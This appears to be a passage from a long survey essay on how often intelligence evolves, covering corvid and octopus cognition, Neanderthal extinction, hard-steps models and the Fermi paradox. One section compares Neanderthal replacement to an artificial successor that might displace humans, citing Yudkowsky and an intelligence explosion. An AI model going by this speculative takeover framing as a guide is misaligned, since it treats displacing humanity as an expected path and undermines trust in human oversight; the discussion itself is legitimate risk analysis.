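New Caledonian crows make hooked probes out of twigs and leaves to reach food. Nobody had recorded Sunda crows using tools until December 2023, when some at Singapore Zoo pulled food out of closed containers with a hooked stick, as Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin report in *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* (2025). According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, scrub-jays that have stolen from other birds will move their own food if another bird watched them hide it, but jays that have never stolen do not.

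Parrots are about as capable. Goffin's cockatoos make several different tools and use them one after another, and the kea of New Zealand sets off baited traps with sticks. Elephants break off branches to swat flies, and dolphins match or beat monkeys and apes on some memory problems. One species of octopus carries shells to use later as shelter.

*Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) collects the evidence on when these abilities appeared. It relies partly on the encephalisation quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. An average mammal scores 1, dolphins score 4 to 5, and the ancestors of elephants scored about 0.2 some 35 million years ago.

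| Group | Last common ancestor with humans | When large brains or similar abilities appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Crows and their relatives | About 320 million years ago | Oldest fossils about 15 million years old |
| Parrots | About 320 million years ago | Probably 30–40 million years ago |
| Dolphins and other toothed whales | About 85 million years ago | Two surges, about 35 and 15–20 million years ago |
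| Elephants | Before the dinosaurs died out | From about 30 million years ago |
| Octopuses | Nearly 600 million years ago | Mostly within the last 100 million years |

Mussini counts at least eight separate origins of social, tool-using intelligence in the last 100 million years. Three of these are among the primates: apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys.

Birds are an especially good test because their brains look so unlike ours. Mammals do much of their complicated thinking in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds have clumps of neurons instead, and early twentieth-century anatomists concluded that birds acted mostly by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that one of these clumps, the dorsal ventricular ridge, had circuits much like those of the neocortex, and he argued that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found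 that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how the two camps kept to their own methods for decades.

Two studies in the journal *Science* in February 2025 combined the methods. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected chick embryos on different days with a marker for newly formed cells, and compared the results with mice and geckos. The finished circuits are similar, with one kind of neuron receiving signals from the senses, another combining them and a third sending the result elsewhere. But the neurons form in a different order and come from different regions of the embryo. In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive signals form first,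 whereas in the mouse other neurons form before them.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued cells in the bird pallium. Birds share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but their excitatory neurons have diverged outside the hippocampus. A third study found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these brain regions develop.

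Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, using some inherited parts. This is strong evidence that the circuits converged, but weaker evidence that intelligence did, because the researchers studied sensory circuits in chickens, mice and geckos, and didn't include especially intelligent birds such as crows.

### Culture that builds on itself

No other animal has come close to building a radio. The usual explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves on what earlier ones worked out, until people can do things none of them could have invented alone. Anthropologists compare this to a ratchet because improvements accumulate without slipping back.

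Many animals have culture in a weaker sense. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years and capuchin monkeys for over 3,000, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. But some researchers think apes don't copy skills from one another at all. Under this "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, each chimpanzee reinvents nut-cracking for itself, perhaps after noticing others' interest in nuts and stones. A culture like that can't accumulate anything beyond what one animal could discover alone.

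Two experiments have weakened this hypothesis. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, researchers gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released food only if they put a ball in a drawer and closed it. None solved it in three months. The researchers then taught the trick to one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned it. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes a similar result with a two-step puzzle box. Colonies without a trained bee never opened it, but some bees learned from a trained companion.

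In both experiments humans supplied the invention. The evidence from wild animals is more tentative. Bighorn sheep that people moved to new ranges did not migrate at first, but over several generations the flocks got better at following the fresh spring grass uphill. New Caledonian crows make leaf tools in regional designs that may be successive improvements on one original. According to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, animals typically make one kind of solution more efficient, whereas many human inventions combine different physical effects. Pigeons can improve a route, for example, but a steam engine requires heat, pressure, metalworking and much else.

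### Is there a niche for intelligence?

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, a mid-1990s exchange about whether to search for alien radio signals, the biologist Mayr and the astronomer Sagan disagreed about how to interpret this record. Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, of which one founded a civilisation. He thought this meant either that natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence or that high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire. Large brains use a lot of energy, and millions of species do well without them.

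Sagan replied that the search was for the "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creature that could build a radio telescope. Each route to such a creature might be unlikely, but the combined probability of all the routes was not low. He also accused Mayr of using Earth as evidence selectively. Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion depended on generalising from a single planet, and Sagan argued that the same generalisation would imply that planets like ours produce a technological species with billions of years to spare.

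They were counting different things. Suppose each species has a one in 50 billion chance of founding a civilisation, and a planet produces 50 billion species. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Mayr's figure is therefore compatible with civilisations arising on most planets with a history like Earth's. It doesn't show that any arose elsewhere, because he got the figure from the one planet where we already know a civilisation arose.

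Mayr added that only one of at least twenty human civilisations had developed radio. Sagan answered that Europeans destroyed the Aztecs before anyone could find out what they would have done. He was right that a winner can remove the evidence that others would have made the same advances, but this doesn't show that the Aztecs would have built radios.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris made the broadest case for convergence in *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003). Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight independently. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes, and South American relatives of the marsupials evolved sabre teeth like those of sabre-toothed cats. He argues that only a limited number of designs work, so evolution repeatedly produces them, and that a mind like ours is one of them.

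The obvious objection to Conway Morris is that his most important example, human intelligence, has evolved only once. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011) compares it to feathers and the elephant's trunk, and attributes his conclusion to his religious faith. His motives don't affect whether he is right, and how often a trait has evolved depends on how narrowly one defines it. The trunk evolved once, for example, but grasping organs evolved many times. Problem-solving has evolved repeatedly but civilisation has arisen only once, so Conway Morris needs to show that problem-solving tends to lead to civilisation.

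Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, denies that intelligence recurs. He uses the name "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis" for the idea that an intelligence niche is waiting for a species to fill it, after the 1968 film in which apes take over once humans lose the power of speech. The best evidence for the idea is a graph by Harry Jerison that shows relative brain size rising over 200 million years. Lineweaver points out that humans chose to plot brains because ours are unusually large. Plotting nose length along the ancestry of elephants would show a similar trend towards trunks. In most of the other lineages on Jerison's graph, relative brain size stays flat after they split from ours.

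Dolphins and birds are exceptions, but Lineweaver doesn't think they are independent evidence. They inherited heads, small brains and the genes that regulate brain growth from ancestors they share with us. He estimates that the lineages that evolved eyes independently had been separate for only about 12% of the history of life. Aliens would share none of that history with us. He adds that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, though that would be difficult underwater and without hands.

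Mussini has a good answer about the octopus. Its last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain, so an inherited brain can't explain its abilities. Octopuses also evolved long after that split, so they haven't had 600 million years to build telescopes. Lineweaver can still reply that the ancestor had neurons, and nobody knows how readily those would evolve elsewhere. The evidence for recurrence is therefore good only for planets that already have animals with nervous systems, and poor for planets in general.

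In an interview reposted by The Daily Galaxy, Lineweaver also treats land masses that were isolated for up to 100 million years as natural experiments. He says New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America produced nothing "more human-like than when it started". That is too strong, because New Zealand has the kea, an intelligent parrot, and the modest-brained monkeys that reached South America gave rise to capuchins, which have larger brains and use stone hammers. But neither place produced a second civilisation, which is the result he cares about most.

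### Counting from a sample that contains us

Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must belong to a lineage in which it did. We would therefore find it in our own history whether it were common or extremely rare, so other lineages are better evidence. Mussini lists seven origins of social, tool-using intelligence outside the apes, none of which led to a civilisation.

Suppose each of the seven had the same independent chance of success. Even if that chance were as high as about 35%, all seven would fail one time in twenty. If it were one in a billion, they would all fail almost every time. We therefore can't tell from seven cases whether success is fairly likely or extremely unlikely, and some of these lineages may need more time.

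Mussini tries to narrow this down with timing. Clever, social animals have existed for 100 million years at most, and complex life may last another 800 to 1,200 million. If the last step to civilisation were very unlikely but happened anyway, it would be about equally likely to happen at any time in that period, so the chance of it happening in the first 100 million of 1,300 million years would be about 8%. This is modest evidence that the step isn't very unlikely, though the argument depends on the Earth staying habitable for as long as he assumes. Astronomers apply similar reasoning to hard steps across the whole history of life.

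He concludes that *Homo sapiens* is probably the first civilisation-building species on Earth and, all else being equal, unlikely to be the last. As the number of species grows, he argues, more lineages reach high intelligence by chance even if nothing favours it, so the gaps between civilisations should shrink. He thinks crows, parrots or dolphins might need ten million years to build one, so his argument supports Denkenberger's lunar archive more than it supports expecting another civilisation soon.

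### Would an earlier civilisation have left traces?

The count of one would be wrong if there had been a civilisation before ours. In a 2019 paper, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank called this possibility the Silurian hypothesis, after the intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They didn't believe that an earlier civilisation had existed, but they wanted to know how anyone could detect one.

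Ruins would be little help in finding an earlier civilisation, because hardly any of the Earth's surface is more than a few million years old. Very few animals become fossils, so a species that lasted as briefly as ours has so far might leave no bones for us to find. Schmidt and Frank suggested looking for a thin layer of rock with unusual chemistry. Burning coal and oil changes the proportions of carbon isotopes, and an industrial species might also leave plastics, synthetic chemicals or plutonium. Natural events can leave some of the same traces, as when a sudden release of carbon about 56 million years ago warmed the planet by at least five degrees. A civilisation that learned to live sustainably would last longer but might leave a fainter layer, so the longest-lived civilisations could be among the hardest to detect.

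Mussini argues that an earlier civilisation should have had clever relatives, as ours does. Human civilisation came after primate brains had grown for tens of millions of years, and other primates still show some of the stages. Troodontids had the largest brains for their body size of any known dinosaurs outside the birds, but their brains were about the same relative size as those of ostriches and chickens. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals from about 255 million years ago, had an encephalisation quotient (EQ, a measure of brain size relative to body size) of 0.52, well below the average for living mammals. After the dinosaurs died out, mammals' bodies grew first, and their brains caught up about ten million years later.

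This makes a civilisation among large vertebrates on land very unlikely, but the test has gaps. Mussini describes the fossil record of crows as fragmentary, with no good record of how their brains grew. Octopuses are mostly soft tissue and fossilise badly. An intelligent lineage of small birds or soft-bodied sea creatures could have lived and died out without leaving a skull to measure. Such a lineage would have left Schmidt and Frank's chemical layer only if it had industry, and nobody has found a layer that requires an industrial explanation.

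### When there were several kinds of human

Earth seems to have had only one civilisation, but it had several species of toolmaking humans until quite recently. *Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago and shared the planet with at least six other kinds of human.

| Other humans | Where they lived | Latest widely accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo naledi* | Southern Africa | 335,000–236,000 years ago |
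| *Homo erectus* | Africa and Asia, last on Java | 117,000–108,000 years ago |
| *Homo luzonensis* | The Philippines | At least 50,000 years ago |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | Bones to 60,000 years ago, tools to 50,000 |
| Neanderthals | Europe, western and central Asia | About 40,000 years ago |
| Denisovans | Siberia, Tibet and probably much of eastern Asia | 48,000–32,000 years ago |

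Neanderthals are the closest thing to a second intelligent species on record. Their brains were as large as ours. They used fire, glued parts into composite tools, made ornaments and may have carved patterns. Mussini thinks nobody can say whether they could eventually have built a civilisation, but for a long time their technology was not fundamentally different from that of *Homo sapiens*. Their intelligence doesn't count as a separate origin, because both species inherited much of their ability from ancestors they shared before they split more than 430,000 years ago.

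In a 2014 study of 40 sites, Tom Higham and colleagues dated the end of typical Neanderthal toolmaking in Europe to between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago. They estimated that Neanderthals and modern humans had overlapped there for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Researchers have four main explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, and most researchers combine at least two.

**Competition.** The newcomers may have hunted more efficiently, traded over longer distances or had more children. The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated in 1989 that a 2% difference in mortality could have driven the Neanderthals extinct in about 30 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. In 2020 the climate physicist Axel Timmermann simulated both species spreading and competing across Eurasia as the climate changed. The simulated Neanderthals died out at about the right time and place only if *Homo sapiens* was better at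 exploiting food. He chose the size of that advantage to match the record, so the simulation shows that competition could have caused the extinction but is weak evidence that it did.

Neanderthals may have died out partly because there were so few of them. Estimates from DNA usually put their breeding population in the low thousands. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 over 10,000 years, without any rivals. Inbreeding alone was likely to wipe out only the smallest. When they added random swings in births and deaths and the difficulty of finding mates when people are thinly spread, populations of every size could die out. In another 2019 simulation, by Anna Degioanni and colleagues, a 2.7% fall in the fertility of the youngest mothers caused extinction within 10,000 years, and an 8% fall caused it within 4,000.

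Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) went further and gave neither species any advantage. In their model, bands die out at random and other bands take their place. Because new bands of *Homo sapiens* keep arriving from Africa and no Neanderthals go the other way, the Neanderthals eventually disappear, even if they were as intelligent as we are.

**Climate.** Stalagmites from Romania record severe cold spells about 44,000 and 40,500 years ago, and Michael Staubwasser and colleagues argued in 2018 that these emptied parts of Europe before *Homo sapiens* moved in. But Neanderthals had already survived full ice ages, and in Timmermann's simulation, sudden climate swings alone did not wipe them out. The cold probably mattered mostly because their numbers were low or rivals were ready to take their land.

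Absorption into *Homo sapiens* through interbreeding explains why most people outside Africa get 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, but probably not why all Neanderthals vanished so quickly. In 2024 Leonardo Iasi and colleagues dated most of the interbreeding to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. One man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. In 2025 Andrea Amadei and colleagues calculated that a steady trickle of immigrants from a much larger population could replace almost all Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years. That is longer than the two species overlapped in Europe, and the late European Neanderthals whose genomes researchers had sequenced by 2018 show no sign of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors.

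The Neanderthals' low numbers make each of the other explanations more plausible, and competition best explains why they disappeared when they did. But *Homo sapiens* did not always prevail. Our species reached what is now Israel more than 170,000 years ago, yet by about 60,000 years ago Neanderthals were living there and signs of *Homo sapiens* are scarce.

### What the Neanderthals can tell us about successors

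If the last other humans died out about 40,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* has been the sole human species for only about 13% of its existence. In that sense, having a single intelligent species is unusual. But Yudkowsky's argument requires it to be unstable, and the fossil record doesn't show that. In Europe, coexistence between two human species was unstable. It left *Homo sapiens* alone, and that has now lasted roughly ten times as long as the European overlap.

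The record better supports the premise that a new intelligence displaces an old one. The Neanderthals disappeared without any known war of extermination, and perhaps without being less intelligent than modern humans. A slight advantage in raising children, or a steady supply of newcomers, could have been enough for modern humans to replace them. This is a reason to doubt that we would be safe from a successor just because it had no reason to hate us.

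The comparison fails in several ways. Neanderthals didn't make *Homo sapiens*, so "successor" doesn't mean the same thing in both cases. Nobody designed *Homo sapiens*, so nobody could have made the species kinder, delayed its arrival or decided against it, as people building an artificial mind can try to do. Neanderthals also had no influence on the behavior of *Homo sapiens*, which never depended on them for repairs or electricity.

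The two species were also close relatives. They competed for the same caves and reindeer, but they could have children together, so some Neanderthal ancestry survived. A machine might not compete with us for shelter, though it could still need land and energy, and it couldn't absorb us by having children with us. Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe for roughly 100 to 200 generations, so possibly no individual noticed that one species was replacing the other. An intelligence explosion could happen within one lifetime, which would leave less time to adapt but be much easier to notice.

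The Neanderthals' extinction may also help explain why only one species has built a civilisation. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether human intelligence is as singular as it looks, and raises the possibility that something prevented two closely related species with human-like intelligence from coexisting. If the first species to reach that level tends to push out its close rivals, we would be alone even if several had nearly reached it. But this can only explain the absence of close rivals, since *Homo sapiens* was not crowding out dolphins or octopuses 40,000 years ago.

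### How long do intelligent lineages last?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) asks whether general intelligence is a good way to survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for billions of years. He finds no sign that cleverness helped animals through mass extinctions. Being small, eating almost anything and living in burrows or water helped animals survive the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Mammals' brains expanded afterwards.

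Klotz also cites a 2016 study, which found that larger-brained mammals have a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Birds of larger-brained species, by contrast, are less likely to die in a given year. Both findings could be true, since a large brain may help an animal survive but leave its species slow to recover after a disaster.

Klotz mainly argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues. He considers this inherent to intelligence, because knowledge that helps a species change the world also helps it wreck the world. His argument is an evolutionary version of Yudkowsky's case for self-destruction, except that Klotz thinks even a well-behaved artificial intelligence would inherit the problem. He concludes that the long-term value of intelligence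 is unproven, but does not claim that humanity is doomed.

Comparing humans with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one species against a lineage of many species. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so at 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* is young but otherwise unremarkable. *Homo erectus* made stone tools and lasted well over 1.5 million years. Klotz admits that he compares us with survivors, since nobody cites the countless simple lineages that died out as evidence against simplicity.

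The sample is also tiny. If species like ours faced a constant risk of extinction and lasted 100,000 years on average, each would have about a 5% chance of surviving 300,000 years. With an average of ten million years, the chance would be 97%. Our survival so far is evidence against very short averages, but it doesn't distinguish an average of a million years from one of a hundred million. No extinct human species is known to have destroyed itself, so their extinctions add no evidence that intelligent species destroy themselves.

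Intelligence may also remove dangers. Klotz considers this the best objection to his argument, but replies that no species has yet prevented its own extinction and that humans seem to create new risks faster than they learn to control them. That may be true of weapons, but humans have made progress against asteroids. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

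## What do our late arrival and the silent sky say about intelligence elsewhere?

Earth's single civilisation is a poor guide to how often other planets produce one, but its timing is more useful. Humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable life, which some researchers take as a sign that intelligence is extremely rare. The lack of evidence of aliens seems to support this view, although it could also mean that civilisations do not last long or are hard to detect.

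### Hard steps

The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago. The Sun is slowly brightening, so complex life probably has about another billion years here, and humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through that whole span. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing is an odd coincidence. How long intelligence takes to evolve depends on biology, while how long a star lasts depends on nuclear physics, so one would expect the two to differ enormously. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a young planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer than that to evolve, and that most planets become uninhabitable first.

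His model treats the path to intelligence as a series of *n* hard steps that have to happen in order. A step is hard if its average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. If each step *i* has a small, constant chance λᵢ per year, the chance that all of them happen within a habitable span *T* is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

This probability is tiny, but only planets that beat these odds have observers. On those planets, every possible set of dates is about equally likely, because a step that normally takes a trillion years is no more likely to happen in one million-year stretch than in another. The dates therefore fall like *n* points thrown at random onto a line of length *T*. They cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, each with the same average length, T/(n+1), and the last piece is the time left after the final step. These averages don't depend on how hard each step was,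 as long as every step was hard.

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and one billion remain, then 5.5/(n+1) = 1, which suggests four or five steps. Carter first estimated one or two, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable until the Sun began to die, about five billion years from now. But a single gap is weak evidence for any particular number. Five steps fit our date best, but the model makes that date 45% as probable with one step and 73% as probable with ten.

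Other gaps in the timeline help a little in estimating the number of steps. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, used slightly different dates and got 3.9 steps from the time remaining and 12.5 from the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear on the young Earth. They settled on six as a cautious middle figure. They also note that scientists have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953, with cells in the role that planets have in Carter's argument. A cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to turn cancerous, and any one cell is very unlikely to collect them within a lifetime. But a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and around 40% of people develop cancer.

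The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the eukaryotic cell (the complex type that makes up animals and plants), animal bodies and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are about 0.8 billion years apart on average, roughly the even spacing the model predicts. Carter's original pair was the genetic code and the last advance in human brains. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers a very similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language.

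### How rare would that make intelligence?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed a list of steps and estimated how long each would normally take, given when it happened. Carter had instead assumed that the steps were hard and counted them. They started by treating every order of magnitude of duration as equally likely, from the few minutes in which a bacterium can divide up to 10^19 years. They then revised these estimates using the dates of the steps, accounting for the fact that no observers would arise on a planet where the steps took too long.

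A version with three steps (life, eukaryotic cells and intelligence) started with a 27% chance that a planet like Earth has better than 1% odds of reaching intelligence in time. The dates cut this to 0.2%. The chance that the odds are better than one in a trillion fell from 51% to 6%. Our galaxy has a few hundred billion stars, so at odds of one in a trillion we would probably be alone in it.

The dates rule out easy steps much better than they rule out hard ones. A step that took a billion years on Earth almost certainly doesn't take ten million on average. But whether its average were 20 billion years or a quadrillion, the planets where it happened in time would look the same. The extreme figures therefore come from the starting assumptions, which allowed such long waits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit this, and worked out how far they would have to restrict those assumptions to get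 a different answer. Even if no step in the three-step version could take more than about 40 billion years on average, there would be only a 10% chance that a planet like ours has better than 10% odds of producing intelligent life.

Finding a second, independent example of one of the steps would change the result much more. Multicellular life evolved over 40 times, so it isn't a hard step under this method. If biologists found a form of life on Earth unrelated to the rest, the origin of life wouldn't be a hard step either.

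### Did life have to wait for oxygen?

Carter assumed that nothing in particular had delayed intelligence, but geologists know of several things that might have. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps. The early atmosphere contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen first became a lasting part of it about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and stabilised near today's level only about 400 million years ago. People cannot live permanently with less than roughly 55% of today's level, and an open fire needs about 88%. By this reckoning, humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history, so our lateness needs no further explanation.

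Mills and colleagues also have to explain why each candidate step seems to have happened only once. They give three possible reasons:

- **Lost evidence.** An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic machinery about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.
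- **The first arrival keeps others out.** Once cyanobacteria could make oxygen, they may have outcompeted any other microbe that was beginning to do so.
- **The step destroys its own starting conditions.** Life began without oxygen, and then filled the air with it.

They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to be likely, because an improbable rise in oxygen would be a hard step in geology instead of biology. They argue that the rise was only a matter of time once photosynthesis began releasing the gas.

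The reply came from Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist at Exeter who has worked on hard steps for years. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays, but argues that rare biological events set them off. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis requires two separate light-gathering systems working together and a unique catalyst that splits water, and the only bacteria that have all this are cyanobacteria. He counts about half a billion years between that invention and the rise of oxygen, and at least another billion between the first eukaryotic cells and the changes that led to large animals. With a total delay *D*, the expected date of the last step becomes

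(nT + D) / (n + 1).

The estimate is about 2.7 hard steps if the habitable span is 5.7 billion years, humans arrived 80% of the way through it, and there was a delay of 1.5 billion years. With no delay, the estimate is four. Watson concludes that there were one or two hard steps in the distant past, followed by the appearance of humans, which he also counts as a hard step because he sees no reason a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years.

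The count of hard steps could also be too low. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models disasters that undo evolutionary steps. In that model, hard steps can come quickly or in clusters, so even spacing is no longer a reliable sign of them.

Both sides agree that the air of Earth-like planets could test their views. If Mills and colleagues are right, telescopes should find oxygen-rich air on many of these planets that are old enough. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with microbes and no oxygen, but will almost certainly not find one with air like ours. Because some reactions produce oxygen without life, he would also want to see a gas such as methane. Until astronomers have such observations, the fossil dates are a reason to suspect that intelligence is rare, but a weaker reason than they seemed in 2021.

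### Where is everybody?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that, so a single early civilisation that kept spreading would have reached us long ago. In 1998 Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes dead matter so unlikely to become a civilisation spread across the stars. He listed nine steps on the way, of which eight are in our past and the ninth is the expansion itself.

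The filter's location matters a great deal to us. If one of the first eight steps is nearly impossible, humanity has already been lucky. If all eight are easy, something reliably stops species like ours, and Yudkowsky's extinction state would be the obvious candidate. This is why some people would regard fossils on Mars as bad news. A second origin of life so close to home would rule out one of the best candidates for a filter in our past and make one in our future more likely.

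Many scientists who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have examined so little of the sky. It seems puzzling partly because of the Drake equation, which multiplies seven numbers to estimate how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains: the rate at which stars form, the share with planets, the number of habitable planets per star with planets, the shares of these that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. People usually put in their best guess for each number and often get an answer in the thousands or millions.

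*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this method with a toy example. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, and a galaxy has 100 billion stars. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, each star has a one in a billion chance, so the galaxy should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make an empty galaxy likely, which the average doesn't show.

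They then replaced the single guesses in the Drake equation with ranges. The range for the origin of life was enormous, because chemists have no good theory of how often it happens. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before taking any searches into account, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. How much the silent sky should change those estimates depends on which signs of other civilisations we have failed to find.

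| What astronomers haven't found | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | In the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 52% | 38% |
| A civilisation among 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| A civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| A galaxy whose inhabitants use most of its starlight | 66% | 54% |
| Any sign that someone once settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

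Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably behind us. The silence mainly lowers estimates of the most uncertain factor, the origin of life. It cuts the median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but that of a civilisation's lifetime by a factor of two at most. They therefore consider the silence very little evidence that humanity will soon die out.

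This conclusion depends on the current uncertainty in biology. They say it could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. If telescopes find oxygen on many planets, as Mills and colleagues expect, much of that uncertainty will disappear, and the explanation for the silence will have to lie in a later stage.

### A limit of 5,000 years?

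Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, work in the opposite direction. They fix the doubtful biological factors at the most optimistic values and see what the silence then implies about how long civilisations last. They assume that the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, that each stays habitable for five billion years, and that every one of them produces a technological species exactly once. If a civilisation lasts *L* years, the number that exist at any moment is

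1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000.

If we are the only one, *L* can't be much more than 5,000 years. The two physicists stress that this is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction of anyone's collapse.

The limit changes by the same factor as the assumptions. The plausible range given for the number of Earth-like planets, 100,000 to ten million, would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in a thousand produces a technological species, the limit rises to five million years. Given the work of Sandberg and colleagues, there seems little reason to assume that every such planet produces one and let only the lifetime vary.

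Silence alone is also not enough to support the figure. Astronomers haven't noticed another civilisation, but they can't rule out one on the far side of the galaxy. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that two civilisations would need to last about 100,000 years to find each other, and they accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are "fully consistent" with what we see. So even if every suitable planet produces a technological species, the silence is evidence only against lifetimes above about 100,000 years.

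The model also allows each planet only one technological species and one collapse. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) relaxes this by letting planets fall back a stage and advance again.

### Aliens who expand

The hard-steps model also makes our arrival look puzzlingly early. We appeared late in the life of the Earth, but 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times longer. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing intelligence. Most civilisations should therefore appear around small, long-lived stars in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than 1% of civilisations should appear as early as ours if such planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years.

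They explain our early date by a deadline. Suppose some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they spread at a steady high speed, visibly change the regions they take, and stop only when they meet one another. Nobody like us can arise in a region after they take it. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before the space filled up, so our early date is no longer surprising.

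The model has only three unknowns, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from observation. They take the number of hard steps from Earth's history, and estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin. They infer from the empty sky that these civilisations expand quickly. Slow expansion would probably leave huge altered regions visible in the distance, but the edge of a region growing at close to the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so few observers would see it coming. These estimates imply that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

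If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, then for even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 of them can ever become grabby. For one to be active in our galaxy now, the fraction must be below one in ten million. So either ours is the only civilisation our galaxy has had, or civilisations like ours almost never expand, which would be a Great Filter in our future.

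All of this depends on planets around small stars being habitable and on there being several hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues noticed the same puzzle but concluded that something must make planets of red dwarfs, the most common small stars, over 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life. Flares from the star are one possibility. The puzzle also shrinks if Watson is right that there were only two or three hard steps. Treating our date as a typical starting point is another bold assumption, since humans have not become grabby and may never do so.

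### Would a successor be visible?

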